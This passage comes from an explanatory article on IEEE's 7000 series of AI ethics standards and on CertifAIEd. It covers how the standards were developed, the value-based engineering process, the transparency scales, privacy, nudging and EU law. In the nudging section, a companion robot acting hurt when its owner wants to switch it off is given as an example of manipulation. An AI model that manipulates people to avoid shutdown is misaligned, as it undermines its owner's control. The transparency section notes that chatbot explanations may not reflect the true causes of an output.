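# The IEEE 7000 standards and the CertifAIEd ethics certification

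## Ethically Aligned Design and the standards projects that followed it

The IEEE 7000 series is a family of voluntary standards on the ethics of AI systems and related technologies. IEEE, an international association of engineers, began the work in 2016 and has published eleven documents in the series. They cover subjects such as transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias and the process design teams use to take people's values into account. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a programme begun in 2018 that certifies the ethical properties of AI systems. The standards and the programme both grew out of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations published in two drafts and a first edition between 2016 and 2019.

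### IEEE and the Global Initiative

IEEE calls itself the world's largest technical professional organisation. In 2019 it had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. It publishes journals, holds conferences and develops technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). The best known of these standards is 802.11, the one behind Wi-Fi. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) puts IEEE SA's membership at more than 7,500 individuals and 380 companies.

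IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in April 2016, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a news item from the British research institute Horizon. The roboticist Raja Chatila chaired the Initiative, with Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice chair and John C. Havens as executive director. IEEE credits its former general counsel, Eileen Lach, with much of the early push inside the organisation. IEEE prefers the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (AIS) for AI systems and the products that contain them, because the Initiative's members found "AI" too vague.

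The Initiative wanted engineers involved because an AIS, which is built to reduce the need for human intervention, raises concerns about privacy, discrimination, loss of skills and the security of critical infrastructure. It argued that society would get the full benefit of the technology only if its makers aligned it with society's values, and that technical communities therefore had to examine their own values. Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE SA, gave a more practical reason at the launch of the first design standard (IEEE, 2021). He said that people who use a product may know nothing of the ethical choices inside it, so the manufacturer has to deal with those choices from the start of design.

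IEEE also had the advantage of international reach. Most earlier efforts on the ethics of robots and AI had been national, as the roboticist Alan Winfield (2016) noted in explaining why he "jumped at the chance" to join. Winfield writes as an insider, since he co-chaired the Initiative's committee on general principles and later chaired the working group on transparency.

### Two drafts and a first edition

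Each committee of the Initiative wrote its own part of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Members held most of their meetings by telephone, and Winfield recalled a very demanding timetable. The first draft, in December 2016, had eight sections and over one hundred contributors. IEEE issued it as a request for input and received more than two hundred pages of comments. A second draft followed in December 2017 with five new sections and drew over three hundred more pages of comments. Both drafts offered only "candidate recommendations", since the committees were still weighing alternatives.

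The first edition of 2019 ran to 294 pages, by Tech Monitor's count, and dropped the word "candidate". By then more than a thousand people from six continents had taken part. The edition rests on eight general principles:

1. Human rights: creators and operators respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: creators treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success.
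3. Data agency: people can access and securely share their data, and keep control over their identity.
4. Effectiveness: creators and operators provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose.
5. Transparency: it is always possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. Accountability: the system provides an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. Awareness of misuse: creators guard against all potential misuses and risks.
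8. Competence: creators specify, and operators keep to, the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires.

Most of the remaining chapters consist of "issues", each followed by recommendations. The Initiative expected a design team to pick out the principles and chapters relevant to its product and work through the issues one by one as a simple impact assessment. Some recommendations are fairly concrete. Before building social norms into a machine, for example, designers should identify the norms that apply to its tasks in the particular community where it will operate. Others are closer to policy, such as that AIS should always remain subordinate to human judgment and control, and that nobody should grant them rights equal to human rights in the foreseeable future.

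Several of the principles make absolute demands that may be impossible to meet. No manufacturer can guard against *all* potential misuses, and a system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no unambiguous rationale for each decision. The Initiative conceded that coding human rights directly into a system may be difficult or impossible. It also set no threshold for meeting a principle, which leaves an outsider with little to check.

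The first edition of Ethically Aligned Design has no chapters from the committees on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of artificial general intelligence, although all three had been working. IEEE attributed this to timing. Its review before publication also considered how mature each chapter was, whether it fitted IEEE's existing policy statements, and whether IEEE could stay neutral in areas where it might later become active.

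*Ethically Aligned Design* has modest formal standing. The Board of Governors of IEEE SA endorsed it and offered it to governments and businesses "for consideration and guidance", but IEEE stated that the views were those of the contributors and disclaimed liability for any use of the recommendations. A company that claims to follow the document is therefore claiming to follow published advice. The European Commission's expert group on AI nevertheless named the document as a major source of inspiration in its draft ethics guidelines.

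### From a recommendation to a standard

By the time of the first edition, IEEE had authorised fourteen standards projects, numbered P7000 to P7013. The P marks a project still in draft; on publication IEEE drops it and adds the year of approval, as in IEEE 7000-2021. According to IEEE, the series was IEEE SA's first to focus explicitly on the societal and ethical issues of a field of technology. Eight of the fourteen came out of committees of the Global Initiative. The affective computing committee, for instance, inspired the project on nudging, and the personal data committee inspired four projects.

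The recommendations and the standards developed at the same time. In the introduction to 7001-2021, the transparency standard, IEEE traces the working group to a recommendation in the general principles section of *Ethically Aligned Design*. But IEEE authorised that project on 7 December 2016, the same month the first draft of the recommendations appeared, and had authorised P7000 in June, half a year before any draft was public.

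Every IEEE standard starts with a project authorisation request, a form that states the title, the working group and the sponsoring IEEE society. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form for P7009, is typical. Havens submitted it on 5 May 2017, with the IEEE Reliability Society as sponsor and Danit Gal, a member of the Initiative's executive committee, as chair of the working group. It was approved on 15 June and was due to expire at the end of 2021. The New Standards Committee makes recommendations on such requests, and the IEEE SA Standards Board decides. The same two bodies handle changes and withdrawals. In December 2025, for example, IEEE approved the withdrawal of a project on batteries for starting engines (IEEE, 2025).

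Volunteers then write the draft. *Wanted*, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's call for new members of the nudging group, described members from system development, ethics, cognitive science, psychology and regulation, and invited anyone interested to write to the chair. Voting is less open. According to StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks standards, experts who want to vote on a draft must either join IEEE SA for an annual fee or pay for that ballot alone.

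If the draft passes the ballot, it goes to the Standards Board for approval, and IEEE publishes it some weeks later. IEEE approved the transparency standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022, which is why the standard is numbered 2021 but has a 2022 publication date (IEEE, 2022). If a standard is not revised within the next ten years, IEEE moves it to inactive status.

### Standards, certificates and laws

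A standard of this kind is voluntary. It binds a company only if the company adopts it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a legislator refers to it in a law. A law applies to everyone within its scope, whether they agree or not, and a regulator or court enforces it. Following an IEEE standard may help a company meet a legal duty, but is not enough on its own.

A certificate is a formal attestation, made after some form of conformity assessment, that a particular product, process or person meets stated requirements. Publishing a standard does not create a certificate for it. IEEE (2021) expressly excludes certification processes and success criteria from the scope of 7005-2021, its standard on how employers handle staff data. An employer's statement that it complies with 7005 is therefore a self-declaration, and anyone relying on it should ask who checked it and against what criteria.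 CertifAIEd has its own sets of criteria, separate from the text of the 7000 standards. The Initiative had wanted more than a private scheme. It held that competent agencies should certify AIS with the participation or control of public authorities.

The standards also differ in what they regulate, so the meaning of a conformity claim depends heavily on which standard it cites. IEEE 7000-2021 is a process standard. It sets out steps for a team to take and record while turning people's values into design requirements. According to the catalogue entry for the joint international edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to be fair or to protect privacy. Two teams could both conform and still build very different products, one considerably worse for its users. The transparency standard is closer to a product requirement because it describes measurable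 levels that an assessor can test in a finished system. IEEE 7007-2021 is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and definitions for people who design robots.

### The projects and their status

The table below draws on IEEE's project pages, its portfolio list of AI standards, and *PARs Under Development*, the project list of one of its standards committees. The most recent IEEE listings for draft projects are dated between January and September 2026. The table stops at P7030, but IEEE has given higher numbers to related work, such as P7100 on the environmental impact of AI.

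| Number | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Process for addressing ethical concerns during system design | Published 2021 |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published 2022 |
| 7002-2022 | Data privacy process | Published 2022 |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published 2025 |
| P7004 | Child and student data governance | In draft |
| 7005-2021 | Employer data governance | Published 2021 |
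| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | No longer listed; no standard published |
| 7007-2021 | Ontology for ethically driven robotics and automation | Published 2021 |
| P7008 | Ethically driven nudging | In draft |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Published 2024 |
| P7009.1 | Interventions when a system behaves anomalously | In draft |
| 7010-2020 | Impact on human well-being (recommended practice) | Published 2020 |
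| P7010.1 | Use of 7010 for environmental and social goals | In draft |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness ratings for news sources | In draft |
| 7012-2025 | Machine-readable personal privacy terms | Published; approved draft issued December 2025 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | No longer listed; no standard published |
| 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Published 2024 |
| 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI partners (recommended practice) | Published 2026 |
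| P7015 | Data and AI literacy | In draft |
| P7016 | Metaverse systems | In draft |
| P7016.1 | Educational metadata in extended reality | In draft |
| P7017 | Design-centred human-robot interaction | In draft |
| P7018 | Security of generative pretrained models | In draft |
| P7019 | AIS and Earth law principles | In draft |
| P7020 | Source integrity in media and public information | In draft |
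| P7021 | Ethical AI in long-term climate projections | In draft |
| P7022 | Trustworthy generative and agentic AI in enterprises | In draft |
| P7023 | Organisational readiness for human-AI identity integration | In draft |
| P7024 | Procurement and validation of forensic technologies | In draft |
| P7025 | Digital humanism principles | In draft |
| P7027 | Safety and trust in domestic and child-facing robots | In draft |
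| P7030 | Ethical concerns of extended reality | In draft |

Of the original fourteen projects, nine have led to a published document, three are still in draft and two no longer appear on IEEE's lists. The two missing projects are P7006, on personal data agents, which was still on Hessami's list in July 2024, and P7013, on facial analysis, which was not. IEEE gives no reason for either absence in its portfolio list. One of the nine published documents, 7010-2020, is a recommended practice, IEEE's term for a document that advises rather than requires. An October 2019 draft was titled a "standard" for well-being metrics, but it had become a recommended practice by January 2020 (IEEE, 2020).

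The work has been slow. IEEE took five years and two months to bring P7000 from authorisation to publication (IEEE, 2021), and slightly longer for the transparency and privacy standards. IEEE's pages give the original starting date for six projects. The shortest of these, the robotics ontology, took about four and a half years. The longest, the fail-safe design standard, took seven years and was published two and a half years after the expiry date on the original form (IEEE, 2024).

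On IEEE's pages, the date of a renewed authorisation can replace the original date. The project on algorithmic bias was already on the 2019 list, and Horizon counts seven years of work, but IEEE (2025) gives the authorisation date as September 2023, which would suggest a project of sixteen months. The nudging project has run longer than any of these had at publication. IEEE authorised it in June 2017 and still listed it as active in August 2026.

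### Free access to the texts

IEEE normally sells its standards, but it offers some as free PDFs through its GET Program, including seven in this series: 7000, 7001, 7002, 7003, 7005, 7007 and 7010. The project page for 7009-2024 does not offer a free copy. More recent standards may also cost money. A reseller priced the approved draft of the standard on privacy terms (IEEE, 2025) at 79 US dollars.

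A joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000-2021 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 through a fast-track procedure (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022, foreword). The joint edition reproduces the IEEE document, so a team that finds the ISO/IEC/IEEE number in a contract can read the requirements in the free IEEE version.

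## Turning people's values into design requirements with IEEE 7000-2021

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out five processes for finding out what people value, deciding which values matter most for a product and turning them into requirements. Organisations of any size can use it with any development method, for new products or revisions of old ones. The approach behind the standard, value-based engineering, comes largely from Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. She built on value sensitive design, a research tradition from the 1990s that has produced more than 200 case studies but no fixed process for companies to follow.

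Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and wrote the first drafts of the standard, and much of the published evidence on the method comes from her institute. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the method in detail. It is based on drafts, so its 14 requirements and 20 recommendations are not clauses of the standard. Their later article, *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022), quotes the published text.

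The table below takes its process names from the joint international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

| Process | Who does the work | What it produces | How the team uses it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Project team | Description of the system, its partners, its settings and the people it affects | To choose stakeholders and brief them |
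| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Value Lead and stakeholders; executives join for the ranking | Ranked groups of values | To decide whether to go ahead, and which values to define first |
| Ethical requirements definition | Value Lead with managers and engineers | Ethical value requirements | As the starting point for design |
| Ethical risk-based design | Engineers and managers | Controls that protect each requirement | As items in the product plan |
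| Transparency management | Managers and engineers, throughout | A Value Register and information for stakeholders | To review decisions after launch |

The Value Lead is a new role for someone who knows enough about ethics, management and engineering to connect the three. Under the standard, managers and engineers share the work, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics".

The introduction to the standard also lists conditions that make it easier to apply, such as an open project culture, commitment from senior leaders and enough time and money. In 2022, Spiekermann and Winkler described them as conditions an organisation must meet. But IEEE states that the introduction is not part of the standard, so anyone checking conformity should look for the requirements in the numbered clauses.

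### Describing the system and the people it affects

A concept of operations is a broad outline of how a system will work. It covers the system's main parts, its users, the data that flows between them and its links to other companies' systems. The team then describes the settings in which people will use the system, if possible after visiting those settings.

From mid-2018 to early 2019, Spiekermann's institute went through these steps with a start-up it calls TM, which was planning a telemedicine service in Austria. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) matches the work to a draft of the standard from August 2019. Patients would speak by video to a TM doctor, who would refer them to a specialist. TM would choose its specialists by asking doctors around the country which colleagues they would go to themselves.

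The team has to imagine many people using the system, because some harms appear only then. For TM, the researchers assumed that recommended specialists would get 30–40% of their business from referrals, and that more than 10% of patients would speak too little German for a consultation.

The outline should also show how much control the organisation has over its partners. TM would have a lot of control over its data on specialists but little over the video chats, because video providers offered only standard contracts. If a partner leaked health data, patients would still blame TM.

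Stakeholders include people who never use the system. TM's direct stakeholders were its patients and its own doctors. Its indirect stakeholders included insurers, the specialists it recommended and those it left out. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the case covered 20 stakeholders, including elderly people without internet access and young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating.

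However, none of these people took part. Instead, 18 pairs of master's students listened to a presentation by TM's chief executive and imagined what each group would think. The case therefore shows how the steps fit together, but it is weak evidence of what patients and doctors would have said.

### Eliciting values with three ethical theories

The Value Lead puts three questions to the project team and the stakeholders, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

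- Utilitarianism: what good or bad effects would the system have on human, social, economic or other values if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people affected in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which of their own principles does the system touch that they consider important enough to preserve in society?

In the TM case, the utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the question about virtue produced the most original ones. One was that doctors who rate each other may become greedy or dishonest. Another was that patients who get used to instant appointments may become less patient.

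One criticism is that all three theories are Western. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that most cultures have some idea of virtue and duty, and point to the Confucian *junzi* and the Buddhist *sīla*. The standard also encourages asking a fourth question, drawn from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition where there is one. The TM case used only the three Western questions.

Value Leads should not start from a ready-made list of principles, since people tend to find what is already on the list. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of values picked privacy as the main issue. Others, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, picked helpfulness. Only the second group visited the shop, so the visit may explain the difference as well as the list does.

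The Value Lead then sorts the answers. One participant in the TM case wondered whether patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The Value Lead had to recognise that the remark was also about honesty, though the participant had named only accountability.

TM's business plan had mentioned 12 values. The participants came up with 467 possible effects on values, 253 positive and 214 negative. With duplicates removed, Spiekermann and colleagues list 93 values, which they grouped into 14 clusters. Naming and grouping them took several days.

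Each cluster groups value demonstrators around a core value. Value demonstrators are the standard's term for the specific ways in which a core value is realised or undermined. For TM, control over health data, data security and anonymity were all demonstrators of privacy. The researchers chose the core values by counting how often participants mentioned them. They warn that this can hide an important value that few people raise, so the Value Lead should also use judgment and check the result with stakeholders.

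### Ranking values and deciding whether to build

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters together. The published standard gives seven criteria, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote in full. In short:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system benefits society and does no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles.
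4. The ranking respects any ethical principles the organisation has already declared.
5. The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

When values conflict, the team ranks one above the other instead of balancing them. Value-based engineering relies on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order. Efficiency, for example, ranks below respect, because people want efficiency for the sake of something else and respect for its own sake. Not everyone will accept Scheler's order, and the seven criteria do not determine which of two values ranks higher when both meet them.

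The law can also change the ranking. In TM's case, the researchers moved privacy above trust because European data protection law is strict about health data.

Ranking values differently can lead to very different products. The researchers advised TM to put knowledge first and become a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases, which would have meant storing and sharing patient data securely. The chief executive preferred to put equality first, so that anyone could find a good specialist. That called for a simpler service that kept as little data as possible.

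An organisation may also decide during the ranking not to build the system. Spiekermann and Winkler treat this as a critical part of the method and expect companies to give up profits that come at the expense of society. A service that exists mainly to sell its customers' data, for instance, would fail the second criterion. The organisation still decides whether to invest, and it has a financial interest in going ahead.

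### From a value to a requirement and a design choice

Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely, so the Value Lead fills in each cluster from the law and the philosophical literature. In the TM case, for example, the participants did not think of data portability, which European law treats as part of data protection.

For each value demonstrator, the team then writes at least one ethical value requirement, which is a requirement on the organisation or the system that the team can trace back to a value. If the core value is privacy and the demonstrator is informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily, using information that a layperson can find immediately and understand. The team should add a measurable threshold where it can, so that the system can be tested against it later.

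TM's choice of equality shows each step from participants' concerns to a design decision. Participants worried that TM might exclude patients because of their insurance status, and that doctors would take less care of patients they met only on video. The researchers placed both concerns under equality, with "loss of care" as one demonstrator. The resulting requirement is to keep information that could bias a doctor against uninsured patients out of the consultation. To meet it, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that the doctor's screen should not show the patient's insurance status.

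Hiding the insurance status would achieve little if no specialist agreed to see the patient. TM would also have had to recruit specialists willing to treat poorer people at an affordable price, which is a task for managers. All five equality requirements that Spiekermann and Winkler give as examples are organisational.

For each technical requirement, engineers identify what could prevent the system from meeting it and design a control against every realistic threat. Where the stakes are high, as with health or security, they also estimate each threat's likelihood and potential damage, match the strength of the control to them, and record the remaining risk. TM would have needed this fuller analysis for privacy. But the case study ended before technical design, so nobody found out whether hiding insurance status would have changed how doctors treated patients.

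The team records the chain from core value to control in the Value Register and numbers each link. The 2020 article recommends adding the names of the executives who approved the ranking, any disagreements among stakeholders and a public statement of the product's values. After launch, the team uses the register to check whether the expected benefits have appeared. If an unexpected harm occurs, the team goes back to the requirements.

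### How the method compares with ordinary product planning

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, a common way of planning which features to add to a product and when. The study recruited 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine service. These 35 appear to be the same students who took part in the TM case, so the two studies are probably not independent.

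The students had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then drew up a roadmap. Several weeks later, after six hours on the ethical theories, they analysed the same product again. Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea in the second round only if the student or team had not already mentioned it.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical analysis (new ideas only) |
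|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas linked to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Utilitarianism produced about nine of the new value ideas, virtue ethics six, and duty ethics two or three. Virtue ethics was hard to replace, since it accounted for 44 of the 47 virtues the students identified across the three products.

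The differences are large, but the study's design favours the ethical analysis. Every student did the roadmap first, and so came to the second task with more training and more time to think about the product. More importantly, students were asked directly about harms in the ethical task, but about technology, competitors and user needs in the roadmap task, so it is not surprising that they listed harms only when asked. A better test would include a group that lists harms without using any ethical theory.

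Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and the use of students. They measured only the number, variety and rarity of ideas. The study therefore supports the claim that the three questions help people think of more values. They did not test the later steps of the standard, or whether the resulting products are better.

Some promotional claims go further than this evidence. In IEEE's launch announcement, Spiekermann said that test users had found ten issues each, and that this showed the method can lead to fewer project risks and "exponential innovation". Ten is also the average number of adverse effects in the student experiment, so the "test users" may well have been students. In 2022 Spiekermann and Winkler wrote that the method detects ten times more harms than ordinary development. The published results do not support any such ratio, because the roadmaps listed no harms.

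### Cost, choice of stakeholders and poor results

The method takes time that many development teams do not have. Spiekermann and Winkler expect development costs to rise because a company needs a permanent Value Lead, more documentation and perhaps payments to stakeholder representatives. The company may also have to give up a preferred supplier that refuses access to its systems. These costs are hardest on small companies such as TM, which had a budget for five people. Changes to an existing product can be especially expensive if they require a new architecture.

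They reply that companies should start early, before the business model is fixed, and do the fuller risk analysis only for high-risk requirements. They also argue that good records save time when something goes wrong. Volkswagen, for example, took months to find out who had decided to build the software that falsified its cars' emissions. This is plausible, but they give no figures to compare with the cost.

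A second objection is that the company selects the stakeholders and could pick people who are likely to approve. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend inviting critics and non-governmental organisations, giving everyone an equal say and adopting a ranking only if the representatives broadly support it. They admit that such people may be hard to recruit and keep. Anyone relying on a Value Register should therefore check who took part and whether it records any disagreement.

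An organization can also follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still get a poor result if its leaders don't act on the serious problems that the process identifies. Participants in the TM case warned that mutual ratings could make doctors envious and dishonest. The chief executive heard this a year into the project and did not want to accept it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then dropped the idea of ranking doctors.

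Teams can also miss problems. In Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment, only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical analysis concerned the environment. The standard's sixth ranking criterion covers the environment, but by then a team may have no environmental values on its list to rank. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms, so a team that puts fairness first has to look elsewhere for ways to achieve it.

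Spiekermann and Winkler accept that it is hard to prove a finished system has realised its intended values. They suggest judging the effort instead, by counting how many clusters of core values the team addressed, and they regard the register as objective proof of good intent. A complete register is useful evidence that a team did the work, but it provides little evidence about whether users are better off, especially as the organisation helps to set the thresholds for its own requirements.

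### International adoption and known users

The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition came out in November 2022 as part of a series on managing the life cycle of systems. An annex relates the standard's processes to those in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 and 12207, the general standards for system and software life cycles, which should help companies that already follow those standards. Adoption by ISO and IEC gives the standard wider recognition, but it is not evidence that the method works. IEEE states that it does not independently test the information in its standards or the soundness of the judgments they contain.

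Documented users are harder to find. In 2022 Spiekermann and Winkler named two organisations that had tried the method: TM and Yoma, UNICEF's online platform for young people. Yoma's chief technology officer told Spiekermann in a 2021 interview that value-based engineering would mean an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, given to the method's main author in the year the standard came out. The CertifAIEd mark does not certify conformity to IEEE 7000, so its holders do not count as users, even though CertifAIEd and an annex of the standard both use the term "Case for Ethics".

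## The standards on transparency, data privacy and nudging, and their place in EU law

IEEE 7001-2021, the transparency standard, grades how easily people can find out what an autonomous system did and why. It applies to any system that makes its own decisions in response to data, from care robots and driverless cars to chatbots and loan recommendation software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the scheme as it stood in draft, so a team applying the standard should check the wording of each level in the final text, which is free.

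### Five groups of people, with a scale for each

Under the standard, information counts towards transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and presented in a form the recipient can understand. An engineer and a patient need different information, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- Users need to understand what the system is doing and predict what it will do next.
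- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system.
- Accident investigators need a record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and see how the company manages quality and risk.

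Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Level 1 requires what well-designed systems already had in 2021 or could easily add. The working group set the higher levels above normal practice, and some depend on techniques that researchers were still developing. At each level, the assessor only checks whether the required feature is demonstrably present.

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

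| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recorder that can play back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
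| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. A designer may offer users the simulation instead of the manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative.

At level 1, the public must be unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and the system must identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with a technical specification and test documents, and at higher levels may need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. For lawyers, the first four levels require certified quality management,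 an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process, and complete audit trails for all three.

### Setting a target and scoring a system

A team can use the scales to write a System Transparency Specification before designing a system, or to carry out a System Transparency Assessment afterwards. The standard does not specify which level is enough. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding this through an ethical risk assessment, for which the British standard BS 8611 gives a method. A system that could do more harm if it failed is likely to need higher levels.

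Their example of a specification is a fictional company, nextVac, that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. The company talks to staff and cleaning contractors, then sets transparency targets of level 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It also records why it is not aiming higher. For instance, users do not need a "why" function because lights and sounds can explain the cleaner's few behaviours. nextVac then drafts a product design, assesses its ethical risks and revises it until it is feasible and acceptable.

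One of these targets, level 3 for investigators, might have been difficult to meet. It requires a log that follows an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues say that robots in general did not yet have such a standard.

They also assess RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, face recognition and an internet-connected chatbot:

| Group | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
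| Users | 2 | A manual that warns parents about the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | Certification under a European safety standard for electric toys, and a description of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
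| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The toy's score for investigators is based on the assumption that the maker added an event log after the risk assessment showed that the original design had none. Without one, the toy would probably have scored 0 for this group.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A company could therefore claim compliance by providing only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and say that companies should report the result for each group.

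### What a high score leaves unproved

A high score shows that information is available, not that the system is safe, fair or accurate, or that people understand the information. RoboTED's risk assessment identified the risks that children might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared for them. The toy reaches level 2 for users partly because its manual includes a warning to parents about these risks, but the score does not measure whether the warning works.

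More explanation can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. They also note that some of RoboTED's explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

Two assessors may also disagree about the same system. *AI Watch*, a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), found that the draft used terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" without defining them precisely. The reviewers also thought it was unclear how to systematically assess the highest levels, such as those that require explanations in natural language.

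IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, covers chatbots, but IEEE approved it almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the requirements are easy for a chatbot built on a large language model to meet. It can say that it is an AI system, and its operator can log every input and output. A manual that explains how it will behave in different circumstances is harder to write, because people can ask it almost anything.

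The "why" function is harder to judge. A language model can fluently explain an output, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused that output. An assessor who checks only whether the function exists could give level 3 to almost any chatbot. But the standard's definition of transparency requires honest information about causes, and the developer may be unable to show that the model's explanations meet that requirement. Level 4 for investigators has the same problem because it requires the log to record reasons.

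Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system such as a neural network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but still cannot understand its behaviour, and they do not settle the question. They argue that systems that learn are still worth assessing, because a low score shows what is missing. This is reasonable if assessors are willing to give low scores.

### The data privacy process in IEEE 7002-2022

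IEEE 7002-2022 sets requirements for how an organisation manages privacy when it develops or runs a system that uses the personal data of employees, customers or other outside users. According to StandICT.eu, the process runs from policy through development and quality assurance to "value realization", roughly when the organisation benefits from the finished product.

The main tool in IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Data Privacy Process* (2022) is the privacy impact assessment, which a team uses to identify where a system needs privacy controls and to confirm that those controls are in place. The standard also provides procedures, diagrams and checklists that organisations can use to assess their own practices. The main records to ask for are therefore the impact assessment and the completed checklists.

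The General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm in the EU to build data protection into its systems and to carry out an impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk, but it largely leaves the firm to decide how its engineers should organise this work. IEEE 7002 can help by giving lawyers, engineers and testers a common procedure and a set of records to show a customer or regulator. Following it does not give the firm a lawful basis for using the data, and a firm with a well-developed privacy process may gain little from it. The firm also carries out the checks itself unless it brings in an outside assessor.

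### The unfinished standard on nudging

An older version of IEEE SA's P7008 project page defines nudges by AI systems and robots as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" that aim to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The definition covers both a reminder to take medicine and a companion robot acting hurt when its owner wants to switch it off.

The project originally aimed to describe typical nudges and the concepts needed to design them ethically. IEEE SA's current page, *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, emphasises process more. Organisations would have to follow set steps for design, monitoring and evaluation, and produce specific documents to show that they had tried to prevent harm. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society adds that the work covers the effects of nudges after deployment.

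P7008 is still an unpublished draft, so nobody can conform to it yet. In December 2025 IEEE extended the project's authorisation to 31 December 2026, and the project will need another extension if the standard is not approved by then. P7008 is not among the board approvals that IEEE SA (2026) lists for June to September. That list does include 7015-2026, on data and AI literacy, which is therefore no longer a draft. StandICT.eu lists P7008 as "Published" but gives no publication date, and IEEE's own page is the better authority.

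ISO and IEC are working on a separate document about nudging, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, which offers definitions, guidelines and use cases. The German standards body invited public comments on the draft from 3 July to 3 September 2026 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)).

### Whether an IEEE standard satisfies the EU AI Act

Following an IEEE standard does not by itself satisfy the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A standard reaches that status in three steps:

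1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for standards that support the law.
2. These organisations, which are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write new standards or adopt existing international ones.
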